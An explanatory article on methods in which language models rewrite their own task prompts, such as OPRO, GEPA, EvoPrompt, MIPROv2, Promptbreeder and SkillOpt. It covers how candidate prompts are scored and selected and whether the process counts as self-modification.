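# Self-Referential Prompt Optimization: Language Models That Rewrite Their Own Instructions

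## What does it mean for a model to rewrite its own instructions?

Self-referential prompt optimization is a family of methods in which a language model writes new versions of its own instructions, a program scores each version on test cases, and the best-scoring version stays in use. The methods exist because wording greatly affects performance and people are bad at predicting which wording will work. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried several phrases with Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. The model solved 71.8% of the problems when its answer opened with "Let's think step by step," 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together," and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step," which combines the two.

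### Prompts and frozen weights

A large language model is a neural network that receives text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives. Part of the prompt, such as a customer's question, usually changes with each use, and another part consists of standing instructions. In a chat product, the operator writes the standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before every user's message. A model's task prompt is its standing instructions for a particular job.

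After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, or "frozen". A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the weights, so it can change only the text it sends.

### The loop

In an invented example, a software company uses a model to sort support tickets into billing, technical and account access. The prompt is "Sort this ticket into one of the three categories." The model's choice matches the staff's on 21 of 30 old tickets. An engineer gives a language model the prompt and a few other tickets that the sorter got wrong, and asks for better versions of the prompt. The sorter had filed one of these tickets, "The app crashed at checkout and now I see two charges", under technical, but staff had filed it under billing. The language model writes three new prompts, and the company tests them on the same 30 tickets.

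| New version of the task prompt | Correct, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| "Read the ticket carefully, then sort it." | 22 |
| "Sort the ticket by what the customer wants done, whatever caused the trouble." | 26 |
| "If the ticket mentions money, choose billing." | 19 |

The prompt with 26 correct answers replaces the old one, the engineer collects the remaining wrong answers, and the next round starts from there. The whole method is this cycle of proposing prompts, running and scoring them, and keeping the best one, which software can repeat for hundreds of rounds without a pause.

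The optimizer model writes new versions of the prompt, called candidates. It follows fixed instructions for writing them, called the meta-prompt. The executor model does the task, here the sorting. Yang and colleagues call it the "scorer LLM", which is confusing because it produces the answers and does not grade them. The score is the number the loop uses to compare candidates.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, wrote the aim as a formula. For an instruction ρ and cases made up of a question Q and a right answer A, the search looks for

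ρ* = argmax E[ f(ρ, Q, A) ],

the instruction with the highest average score f over the cases the system will meet. A real loop only approximates this. It averages over a small sample of cases, and it tries only the candidates that the optimizer model happens to write. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, accordingly describes the outcome as the best prompt observed before the search stops.

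### Where the score comes from

The score is easy to compute for the tickets because staff have supplied the right answers. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of score, which they called execution accuracy. Each case counts 1 if the output matches the label and 0 otherwise. They also tried the log probability that the model assigns to the right answer. They expected this softer measure to help early in a search, when most candidates are poor and get similar numbers of answers right.

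If the executor model writes program code, the loop can run the code against tests. Summaries and explanations have no single right answer, so many systems use a judge, a language model that reads the output and grades it. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the prompts and does the tasks, while the stronger GPT-5 only grades outputs that must be judged by their meaning, such as summaries. Other systems score prompts by preference. A person or a judge picks the better of two outputs, and a prompt ranks higher when its outputs win these comparisons. *REprompt* (2026) describes one earlier method that relies on human preferences alone and another in which a language model makes the pairwise comparisons without outside supervision.

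All of these scores only approximate the quality that somebody wants. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a test suite checks only some of a program's requirements. A judge's verdict depends on how the judge interprets its grading rules. Labels are also imperfect, because the staff who sorted the old tickets made mistakes.

### Training, validation and held-out cases

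The winning prompt's score on the 30 tickets used to choose it tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a loop tries 50 prompts, each of which would sort 80% of tickets correctly in the long run. Each has about a 4% chance of getting at least 28 of the 30 right by luck. If their results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them will. The loop would then pick one of these lucky prompts and report an accuracy of at least 93%.

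The usual remedy is to divide the cases into three sets. The optimizer model uses the training cases to find where the current prompt fails, and the loop uses scores on the validation cases to choose between prompts. The held-out cases, which most papers call the test set, are used only once, to score the finished prompt. The ticket company would want 90 sorted tickets, 30 for each set. If the chosen prompt gets 24 of the 30 held-out tickets right, 80% is a fairer estimate of its accuracy than the 87% score that got it chosen, though an estimate from 30 tickets is still rough.

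*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows this scheme. Its optimizer uses 100, 200 or 300 examples, half to find failures and half to choose between prompts. The paper uses a separate test set only for the final evaluation. In *EvoPrompt*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) likewise chose the winning prompt on a development set, another name for validation cases, and reported its result on a test set.

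Yang and colleagues were less strict and by default set no validation cases aside, so the same training problems both guided the search and ranked the candidates. They defended this choice with runs in which validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy, but they also found that training accuracy was often 5% to 20% above test accuracy. Their main table for GSM8K lists the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy for each pair of models. Because the test results were used to select these instructions, the reported accuracies are probably slightly too high.

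### Three degrees of self-reference

In much of this work, one model writes prompts for another. Guo and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3.5 to write prompts for Alpaca-7b, a small open model. This is the lowest degree of self-reference, and strictly speaking it involves none, because neither model rewrites its own instructions.

A model writes prompts for itself when the same weights serve as both optimizer and executor. Yang and colleagues did this with the pre-trained version of PaLM 2-L, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The run started from two instructions, an empty one and "The answer is," with which the model solved 32.2% and 33.3% of the training problems, respectively. The model produced "Here you go:" at step 11, which raised accuracy to 61.3%, and "Let's do it:" at step 13, which raised it to 75.1%. The best instruction the model wrote for itself, "Break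 this down.", scored 79.9% on the test problems, compared with 34.0% for the empty instruction.

That is a large gain, but little of it seems to depend on the model writing prompts for itself. When the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L wrote prompts for the pre-trained version, the best one scored 80.2%, almost the same. Self-reference here means only that one set of weights both writes the prompts and uses them, in separate calls. The loop works the same way with two different models.

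The highest degree lets the model also rewrite the instructions by which it rewrites. In the runs just described, people wrote the directions to the optimizer model and those directions stayed fixed. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, gave the model a collection of mutation prompts instead. These are short instructions for altering a task prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt," and the model alters them as well. In the paper's notation,

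P′ = LLM(M + P) and M′ = LLM(H + M),

where P is a task prompt, M a mutation prompt, H an instruction for improving mutation prompts, and the plus sign joins two texts. H itself is a sentence that the researchers wrote, so the regress stops after one extra level.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than language models. In 1993 Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a neural network that could use special outputs to change any of its own weights, including the weights that did the changing. He presented it as a thought experiment, and its learning algorithm required a lot of computation. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a more scalable version and tested it on image classification and computer games. Later that year, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to plain-language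 instructions with their Automatic Prompt Engineer, in which a language model proposes instructions and the program keeps those that score well. Repeating the cycle improved results only marginally, so they left it out by default. Three methods that appeared in September 2023 were built around repetition: OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting, from Yang and colleagues), EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder. Researchers have since applied similar loops to more than prompts. *CoEvolve* (2026) lists EvoPrompt alongside FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which improve program code, and includes newer systems that revise an agent's memory or the way several agents divide their work. For prompts, *GEPA* (2025) has the model reflect in words on its trials and errors, and compares this mainly with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights.

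### Self-modification without new weights

The ticket company could have trained its sorter instead. Training would have spread the improvement across the model's weights, which are numbers that nobody can read. The company could also have asked the model to check its work and try again, but that would have improved only a single answer. Once that conversation ended, the model would have treated the next ticket exactly as before.

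Prompt optimization, like a conversation, leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its result lasts because the winning text is placed before every later ticket. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, whereas a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil one answer. The company can at least read the text, compare it with the previous version and withdraw it.

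The edit is arguably self-modification because the text persists. In Wahi's notation, a system with prompt p answers an input x according to π_p(y | x) = q₀(y | p, x), where q₀ is the frozen model and y its output. Changing p can change the system's responses to the same inputs, even though q₀ stays the same. In their definitions, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, let an agent's behaviour depend on both the underlying model ψ and its context C, meaning its prompt and memory. By their account, an agent evolves itself if it changes its parameters, context, tools or structure in response to its own experience, in order to do better later. They require the change to have a "persistent, policy-changing effect," which excludes a model that merely follows an instruction in one exchange.

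Zhou and colleagues treat a language model as a computer and the prompt as the program it runs. Programmers call a program that overwrites its own instructions self-modifying code, even though the processor stays the same. By this analogy, a model can rewrite its own prompt without the model itself changing.

The strongest reason to refuse the term comes from Schmidhuber's own use of it. In earlier systems one network had learned to change the weights of a second. He denied in a footnote that these were "self-referential", because some of their weights could change only through ordinary training, out of the networks' own reach. By that standard a prompt loop fails completely. All of the weights are out of reach, and the weights do both the writing and the work. The optimizer that writes the hundredth candidate is the same network that wrote the first, with different text in front of it. Promptbreeder's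 improved mutation prompts do not escape the objection, since the same frozen weights interpret them. Delete the new text and the original system is back. (That people fix the score from outside is a weaker objection. Schmidhuber's network also took its measure of success from outside.)

The disagreement is about what counts as the self. A prompt edit does not modify the model, so Schmidhuber's position is the right one when the question is whether the model is becoming a better designer of models. But the company deployed a model together with a prompt, and the optimizer changed the prompt for every future ticket. That is enough to justify the term "self-referential" when the question is how a deployed system behaves.

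This is still a limited kind of self-modification. In the example, people chose the tickets, wrote the meta-prompt, started the run and put the winner into service. Gao and colleagues also ask that a self-evolving system have some way to explore or start learning on its own, and they class feedback-driven prompting as "proto-evolution". Systems at the far end of their scale diagnose and reconfigure themselves without human intervention, which Gao and colleagues describe as more an aspiration than the current norm.

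## How do the optimizers write and choose new prompts?

OPRO and GEPA make different design choices about what the optimizer model reads before it writes a new prompt and which candidates the loop builds on afterwards. In OPRO, the model's input is a ranked list of old prompts with their scores, and doesn't include any wrong answers. In GEPA, the input is a single prompt and a record of what went right and wrong when the executor model used it.

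### OPRO: a ranked list of past attempts

Before a run on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues randomly drew about 260 of the benchmark's 7,473 training problems (3.5%) and scored every candidate prompt by its accuracy on them.

Each step starts from the meta-prompt, which opens with the 20 best instructions so far, listed from lowest to highest score, with each score rounded to a whole number. Three sample problems from the training set follow, with their correct answers and a marker where the new instruction will go. The meta-prompt ends with a request for a new instruction that is "different from the old ones" and scores as high as possible.

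The program sends this meta-prompt to the optimizer model eight times and gets eight candidate instructions. The candidates differ because the optimizer runs at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets chance affect its choice of words. The executor model then attempts the training problems with each candidate at temperature 0, where it always takes the most likely next word. The program adds the eight instructions and their scores to the history, puts the best 20 in the next meta-prompt, and repeats. A default run lasts 200 steps and produces up to 1,600 candidates and more than 400,000 answers.

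In the best-known run, the pre-trained PaLM 2-L solved the problems and the instruction-tuned version wrote the instructions. Yang and colleagues list these advances:

| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Let's solve the problem." | 60.5% |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." | 63.2% |
| 4 | "Let's break it down!" | 71.3% |
| 5 | "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 73.9% |
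| 6 | "Let's do the math!" | 78.2% |
| 107 | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

None of these sentences, which open the executor model's answer, contains any mathematics.

Accuracy rose almost 18 points in the first six steps and only 2 more in the next hundred, or about five problems out of 260. On the 1,319 test problems, the gap between the last two instructions was wider, 76.3% against 80.2%. (The paper gives 80.2% as both the training and the test accuracy of "Take a deep breath", and in one passage it puts "Let's do the math!" at step 5.) Once the optimizer model has found a much better instruction, it writes more like it in later steps, and these gradually replace the weak ones in the list. Several steps after the discovery, the average accuracy of all eight new candidates jumps, even if none of them beats the best so far.

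To test whether the scored history helps, Yang and colleagues had the same optimizer model write 50 instructions at once from only the starting instruction and the sample problems. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem." The loop had found a better one, "Let's do the math!", after fewer than 50 candidates, so the history seems to guide the writing. The scores are rough, however. The starting instruction got 64.4% in this test and 60.5% in the main run, presumably because the two runs drew different training problems. That difference is about twice the gain from the main run's last hundred steps.

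Other tests used Google's text-bison as the executor model. Listing the instructions from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order, perhaps because models tend to imitate text near the end of their prompt. Results got worse when the meta-prompt left out the scores or the sample problems, but ten sample problems were no better than three. The optimizer model often got stuck on one instruction for tens of steps at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, and often ignored the list of earlier instructions at 1.5 and 2.0.

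OPRO's weakness is that the optimizer model can see that one instruction scored 78 and another 61, but has to guess why. Yang and colleagues tried replacing the random sample problems with problems that earlier instructions had failed on, but the results were about the same. They concluded that the failed cases alone did not reveal the cause of the mistakes.

### GEPA: the record of a run

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the optimizer model much more material about each mistake. It can handle systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. In *GEPA* the loop goes as follows:

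1. The program splits the data into a feedback set (the training cases) and a selection set (the validation cases). It scores the starting prompt on every selection case.
2. It picks one candidate from the pool as the parent, by a rule explained below.
3. It runs the parent on a minibatch, a small random sample of the feedback set, and saves the traces, meaning the model's reasoning, its calls to tools and its outputs. The minibatch in the paper's experiments is three cases.
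4. The optimizer model receives the parent prompt, the traces, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, and writes a revised prompt. If the system has several prompts, the program takes them in turn and revises one per round.
5. The program runs the revised prompt on the same minibatch. If the score has not risen, it discards the revision.
6. If the score has risen, the revision joins the pool and the program scores it on every selection case.
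7. When the budget of runs is used up, the program returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

The evaluator's comments are often text that other methods discard. For example, when code fails to compile, the compiler prints an error message before the score becomes 0, and GEPA passes that message on. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator lists the relevant articles that the system has not yet found. People can also write comments. *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a guide from DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls, uses haiku writing as its example task. If a poem names its season outright, the scoring function gives it 0 and returns the comment "Don't reference the input season verbatim."

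GEPA's meta-prompt instructs the optimizer model to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" and any reusable strategies from the cases and include them in the new prompt, so the prompts grow longer. DSPy's starting prompt was a one-sentence request for a classical haiku. The optimized prompt contains syllable counts, a preference for concrete nouns, limits on adjectives, advice on man-made locations, and a list of common failures.

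The minibatch test takes little compute but is unreliable. If the old and new prompts each get 70% of cases right, and their results are independent, the new prompt will still beat the old one on three cases about a third of the time. GEPA has to weed out such revisions by scoring them on the selection set, which uses most of its budget. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes a variant that makes 20 full passes over the selection set instead of GEPA's 30. It also revises several parents at once. In the original loop, each revision waits for the one before, and a minibatch that the parent answers perfectly uses up a run without exposing any fault to correct.

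GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool, so it can return that prompt unchanged. This happened when Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on HotpotQA with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. GEPA returned the original one-line prompt, and all 500 test answers matched the baseline's exactly. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) extends GEPA to groups of cooperating agents. It revises one agent's prompt while the others stay fixed, and it also returns to the original set of prompts unless the new set does better on the validation cases.

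### Why a prompt with a lower average can survive

GEPA picks each parent from the prompts that score best on at least one case, rather than always taking the prompt with the best average. *GEPA* describes a run that used the best-average rule, found one improvement, and then used up its budget on failed attempts to improve it further.

Suppose the ticket company has three candidates, A, B and C, and a selection set of four tickets, with each answer again scored 1 or 0.

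| Candidate | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

For each ticket, the program records the top score and which candidates reached it. A and B tie for the top score on tickets 1 and 2, A alone has it on ticket 3, and C alone has it on ticket 4. The program then removes every candidate that another one dominates. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every ticket and better on at least one. A dominates B, so the program removes B as a possible parent. No candidate dominates C, because only C gets ticket 4 right. The remaining candidates, A and C, form the Pareto front.

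The program picks the next parent at random from the front, with each candidate's probability proportional to the number of cases it leads. A leads three tickets and C leads one, so A has a 75% chance and C a 25% chance. B has no chance, although its average is twice C's.

C may be worth keeping because it contains something that A lacks, such as a rule for tickets about a locked account that also mention a payment. A revision of C that also handles the ordinary cases could get all four right, while further revisions of A might never add the missing rule. Staying on the front gives a prompt a chance to be revised, but the final choice depends only on the average, so the program would still return A if the run stopped now.

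Giummarra and colleagues recorded a run on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model. Their validation score combined accuracy with correct formatting and completed calls. The one-line starting prompt scored 0.859. The first revision told the model to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, and scored 0.8675. A revision of that prompt added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about the subject matter, and scored 0.9185. Two further proposals failed on the minibatch. The last one to pass scored 0.912, below the leader, but stayed on the front because it did better on some of the 100 validation problems. Scoring the four surviving prompts on all 100 problems took about 400 of the run's 445 scored answers.

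*GEPA* also compares the selection rules on four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B. Always revising the best prompt raised the average score from 48.8 to 54.9, keeping the best four raised it to 54.0, and the Pareto rule raised it to 61.3. This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters, although it comes from GEPA's developers and a single model. The Pareto rule also has a drawback, because a prompt that leads on one case by luck is as likely to be chosen as one that leads because its instructions are better.

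For systems with several prompts, GEPA has an optional step called Merge. If two candidates share an ancestor but have since improved different prompts, Merge combines those improved prompts in a new candidate. It only selects from existing prompts, so the optimizer model writes nothing. Merge slightly raised the average score over the paper's six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it with Qwen3 8B.

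### Other ways to write and choose

ProTeGi, a 2023 method that Yang and colleagues call APO, used written diagnoses before GEPA did. Its optimizer model looks at cases that a prompt got wrong, writes a criticism of the prompt, and edits the prompt to address it. Each round keeps a fixed number of the best prompts, a procedure called beam search. TextGrad applies the idea to multi-step systems. A model criticizes the final output, then uses that criticism to identify what was wrong with the previous step, and so on back to the prompts. *GEPA* classes TextGrad's choice of parent as greedy because it always continues from the best version so far.

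Both methods call their criticisms "gradients". In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. A written criticism is only the model's opinion of what went wrong, so it takes a new test to show whether following it helps.

EvoPrompt needs no diagnosis. It keeps a population of prompts and breeds new ones with fixed instructions that its designers wrote. In its genetic version, the optimizer model receives two parent prompts, combines them, and then alters the result. In its differential version, the model first identifies where two prompts differ and makes its changes there. The program scores the offspring and lets the better prompts replace the worse. (Promptbreeder also breeds prompts, but its breeding instructions change too.)

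EvoPrompt's optimizer model is given neither scores nor sample problems, so it depends heavily on the prompts it starts with. Yang and colleagues started EvoPrompt and OPRO on GSM8K from the same two generic sentences, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer." OPRO's results improved steadily, while both versions of EvoPrompt made the results worse. On a second task, with starting prompts that mentioned sports, the differential version found better prompts. The test comes from a rival group, but its explanation is plausible, because crossing two sentences that contain nothing about the task is unlikely to produce one that does.

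MIPROv2 mainly chooses among candidates it has prepared in advance. For each prompt in a system, it prepares a set of possible instructions and several sets of worked examples, which it takes from runs that the executor model got right. The best instruction may depend on which examples go with it, so MIPROv2 searches for the best combination. In the *GEPA* experiments, it had 18 instructions and 18 example sets for each prompt, or 324 combinations. A system with four prompts, such as the one for the fact-checking benchmark HoVer, has about 11 billion combinations.

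Testing every combination would take too many runs, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimization to choose which ones to try. It starts by treating all options as equally promising, tries some combinations, and updates its estimate of which options tend to appear in good ones. The next trials favour those options. In the *GEPA* experiments, MIPROv2 needed between 2,270 and 6,926 runs per benchmark. Its prompts were also much longer than GEPA's, by up to nine times, because of the examples they included.

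All of these methods must score each prompt by itself, usually with labelled answers. The Prompt Duel Optimizer, from 2025, works without labels by comparing prompts in pairs. In each duel, the executor model answers the same question under two prompts, and a judge picks the better answer. Fifty prompts make 1,225 possible pairs, too many to test thoroughly, so the program has to select which pairs to compare. It estimates how often each prompt beats each of the others, tracks the uncertainty of those estimates, and favours duels between strong prompts whose order is still in doubt. The optimizer model then writes variants of the prompts that win most.

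A related method, DEEVO, has language models debate which of two prompts produced the better output. The debate settles the winner and also supplies the optimizer model with arguments to use when it combines the two prompts. DEEVO turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If prompts A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

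After the duel, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. With K = 32, a prompt that beats an equally rated one gains 16 points. A prompt rated 200 points above its opponent gains only about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

These ratings put every prompt on a single scale, so they cannot represent a cycle in which prompt A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such cycles can arise when prompts are good at different cases. GEPA's Pareto front preserves these differences between prompts, but it requires a score for each case.

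### The methods compared

| Method | What the optimizer model receives | What it may edit | Who or what scores | What the loop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | The 20 best prompts with scores, three sample problems | Nothing: it writes a new instruction each time | Comparison with known answers | The 20 best instructions |
| GEPA | One prompt, its traces and scores, the evaluator's comments | One prompt of the system per round | Any scoring function, with comments if available | All prompts that pass the minibatch; parents come from the Pareto front |
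| ProTeGi | One prompt and cases it got wrong | That prompt, following a written criticism | Comparison with known answers | A fixed number of top prompts |
| TextGrad | Outputs, and criticism passed back from later steps | The prompts in the system | The task's scoring function | The best version so far |
| EvoPrompt | Parent prompts, without scores or sample problems | Their wording, by fixed breeding instructions | Comparison with known answers | A population of good prompts |
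| MIPROv2 | Material about the task, before the search starts | Nothing during the search, which picks instructions and examples from a stock | The task's scoring function | The best combination |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | Prompts that have won many duels | Variants of those prompts | A judge that compares two answers | Prompts with the best records |
| DEEVO | Two prompts and the debate about their outputs | A combination or variant of the prompts | Models in a debate | Prompts with high Elo ratings |

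### Newer methods in 2026

DSPy now includes GEPA among its built-in optimizers and reports that Shopify used it when moving a task from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model. On DSPy's lightest setting, GEPA stops after about six candidates. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes the GEPA algorithm in plain language to an AI agent, which carries out the steps without a special program and stops when three rounds bring no change. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of GEPA for any text with a measurable result. The GEPA project lists program code, vector graphics and configuration files among its uses.

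SkillOpt, which Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) developed at Microsoft and three Chinese universities, is probably the most important new method. It optimizes a skill, a document of procedures and rules that an agent reads before it starts work. SkillOpt normally limits its optimizer model to a few additions, deletions and replacements per step, whereas GEPA's may rewrite a whole prompt. Yang, Gong and colleagues argue that free rewriting can erase rules that were working.

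At each step, the executor model attempts a batch of training tasks. The optimizer model examines the failures and successes separately, proposes edits, and ranks them by how useful it expects them to be. The program applies only the top few. The developers compare this limit to the learning rate in ordinary training, and it usually shrinks as the run goes on. The program accepts the edited skill only if it scores strictly higher than the current one on a separate selection set. Otherwise, it adds the edits and the drop in score to a list of rejected edits, which the optimizer model reads before proposing more edits in that epoch, or stage of the run.

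At the end of an epoch, the program runs the same training tasks under the old and the new skill. The optimizer model looks at what improved and what got worse, then writes longer-term advice into a part of the document that ordinary edits cannot change. This advice must pass the same test on the selection set. The optimizer model also keeps notes for later use on which kinds of edit have helped, but the executor model never receives them.

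The optimizer accepts very few edits. According to Microsoft's article on the method, *SkillOpt*, the final documents in six case studies contained one to four accepted edits each. Their median length was about 920 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which a person can read in a few minutes.

SkillOpt had 7,160 GitHub stars by mid-June 2026, about a month after its release, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A star is a bookmark, so the count suggests interest but does not show that anyone uses the code. Evidence conflicts on whether SkillOpt is better than GEPA. Yang, Gong and colleagues report that SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 of their comparisons, which included GEPA. Giummarra and colleagues, who did not help develop either method, ran both on two benchmarks with two models and found that GEPA scored higher every time.

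## Can the model also improve the way it improves?

Promptbreeder lets the model revise its mutation prompts as well as its task prompts, and several later systems do something similar with program code. Experiments with these systems show that a model can find better ways of making improvements, and that some of these carry over to new tasks. They have not shown that each improvement in the method makes the next one larger or easier to find.

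### How Promptbreeder works

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each usually containing two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The executor model works through a question using the first task prompt, then uses that working and the second task prompt to produce a final answer. In some runs, each unit also contains a few worked examples that ended in correct answers.

The program builds the first units from a short description of the task, which for GSM8K is "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." It adds a random mutation prompt from a list of 56 and a random "thinking style" from a list of 39. Many of the mutation prompts simply ask for a new version, but one reads "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" The thinking styles are general advice, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?"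 The model continues the combined text, and the continuation becomes a task prompt.

The population then changes through tournaments. The program picks two units at random, tests each on a random batch of 100 training questions, and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. One generation pairs off all 50 units, and a run usually lasts 20 to 30 generations. Luck decides many close contests. If two units solve 64% and 60% of problems in the long run, and each gets its own batch, the better one wins only about seven times in ten.

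The program alters the copy with one of several operators, chosen at random with equal probability. Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes, but they describe ten if crossover and context shuffling are counted separately. The success rate below is the share of an operator's uses on GSM8K that produced a unit with a higher score than its parent.

| Class | Operator | What the model reads | Success rate |
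|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order | The task description and "A list of 100 hints:" | 12% for the class |
| Direct mutation | First-order | The unit's mutation prompt and task prompt | 12% for the class |
| Estimation of distribution | Plain list | The population's task prompts in random order, without near-duplicates | 10.7% |
| Estimation of distribution | Rank and index | The same list, ordered from worst to best | 12.7% |
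| Estimation of distribution | Lineage-based | Earlier prompts from the unit's ancestry that were once the best in the population | 26% |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | The task description and a random thinking style | 42% |
| Hyper-mutation | First-order | The hyper-mutation instruction and the unit's mutation prompt | 23% |
| Lamarckian | Working out to task prompt | Correct worked answers, with a request for the instruction behind them | 6.3% |
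| Crossover and shuffling | Crossover | Nothing: the program swaps in another unit's task prompt | None reported |
| Crossover and shuffling | Context shuffling | Nothing: the program replaces worked examples | None reported |

Unlike OPRO, Promptbreeder never shows the model any scores. In early tests, the model did not seem to understand them and copied entries from the list of prompts. The rank-and-index operator lists prompts from worst to best but describes the order as best to worst. This false description is deliberate, because without it the model produced new prompts too similar to the last entry.

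### One unit in a tournament

The following example uses invented scores and, for simplicity, one task prompt per unit. Unit A has the task prompt "Solve the problem in small parts" and the mutation prompt "Make a variant of the prompt."

1. The program draws units A and B. A answers 64 of its 100 questions correctly and B answers 58, so A wins.
2. The program copies A and picks first-order hyper-mutation for the copy.
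3. It sends the model the hyper-mutation instruction H, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", followed by A's mutation prompt M. The model answers with a new mutation prompt, "Rewrite the prompt so that every step is clear." This is M′ = LLM(H + M).
4. It sends the model M′ followed by A's task prompt P. The model answers "Find what the question asks, then work out one quantity at a time." This is P′ = LLM(M′ + P).
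5. The new unit, made up of P′ and M′, replaces B. Unit A keeps P and M.

If the program had picked first-order direct mutation instead, it would have skipped step 3 and applied the old mutation prompt to the task prompt. Hyper-mutation always produces a new task prompt as well, which tests the new mutation prompt once immediately.

### Where the self-reference ends

Besides writing H, the researchers chose the starting lists, the operators and the equal odds of using each, the tournament rule, the training questions and the score. One numerical setting, the temperature at which the model writes new prompts, evolves with the units. Fernando and colleagues point out that the system finds new ways to alter prompts but not to evaluate them.

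Selection also doesn't score the mutation prompts directly. A tournament compares only the answers that the executor model gives under the task prompts, so a mutation prompt survives when the task prompt paired with it wins. Fernando and colleagues calculated how often individual mutation prompts led to better task prompts, but they used those figures only to analyse a run, not to choose between units.

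This indirect selection can still remove bad mutation prompts, because one that turns good task prompts into nonsense will produce a losing unit and disappear with it. In principle, a good mutation prompt can also spread, because the task prompts it improves win tournaments and are copied together with it. Similarly, in biology, a gene that affects how offspring vary can spread with the offspring that do well.

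A new unit's score is a weak signal of how good its mutation prompt is, because most of the score comes from the task prompt it inherited. A mutation prompt that barely changes a good task prompt is safe, while one that makes larger changes, which usually fail but occasionally produce something much better, is likely to die out first. Selection may therefore favour mutation prompts that change little over those that are better at finding improvements.

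Each mutation prompt also gets very few trials. Of the nine operators, two replace the mutation prompt and two use the existing one to write a task prompt. (One of these is the rank-and-index operator, which places the mutation prompt above its list.) If all nine are equally likely, a new mutation prompt writes one task prompt when it first appears and, on average, about one more in any line of descent before hyper-mutation replaces it. To distinguish a mutation prompt that succeeds 24% of the time from one that succeeds 16% of the time, you need roughly 200 uses of each, but a whole run has only 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, spread over many mutation prompts.

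### Is it self-reference that helps, or fresh variation?

Zero-order hyper-mutation has the highest success rate in the table, at 42%. It discards the old mutation prompt and writes a new one from the task description and a thinking style, just as the program does when it builds the first population, so the success of earlier mutation prompts can't influence the result. Fernando and colleagues take the success rates as evidence that hyper-mutation works, but the highest rate is evidence that fresh variation helps.

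First-order hyper-mutation does build on the old mutation prompt, and its success rate of 23% is about twice that of direct mutation. This is better evidence for self-reference, but luck has a large effect on these rates. If the program tests parent and offspring on different batches, an exact copy of the parent would beat it nearly half the time, or less often if the parent's own win was lucky, so an operator that changes almost nothing could have a high success rate.

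The most successful mutation prompts raise further doubts, because four of the six that the paper lists as evolved are close copies of human text. The top one, with a success rate of 24.13%, reads "Please summarise and improve the following instruction." Apart from spelling and punctuation, this is H, the sentence the researchers wrote. The model seems to have copied its own instructions into its answer. The third, at 16.2%, asks for an explanation by a good teacher to a child and is nearly identical to an entry on the starting list. The bottom two, "100 hints" and "A list of 100 hints", are pieces of the wording for zero-order direct mutation. The other two, which both ask for a simpler instruction, look like the model's own work.

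Appendix L of the paper describes ablations, runs that leave out one component to see what it contributes. Each used a population of 10 and 200 evaluations. Fernando and colleagues measured how often the reduced system scored higher than the full one at the same stage, which shows the direction of an effect better than its size. Removing hyper-mutation hurt performance in most cases. Ordinary mutation took its place, so the reduced system made just as many changes, which makes the comparison fairer. But the ablation removed both forms of hyper-mutation together, so it cannot separate the value of improving old mutation prompts from that of writing new ones.

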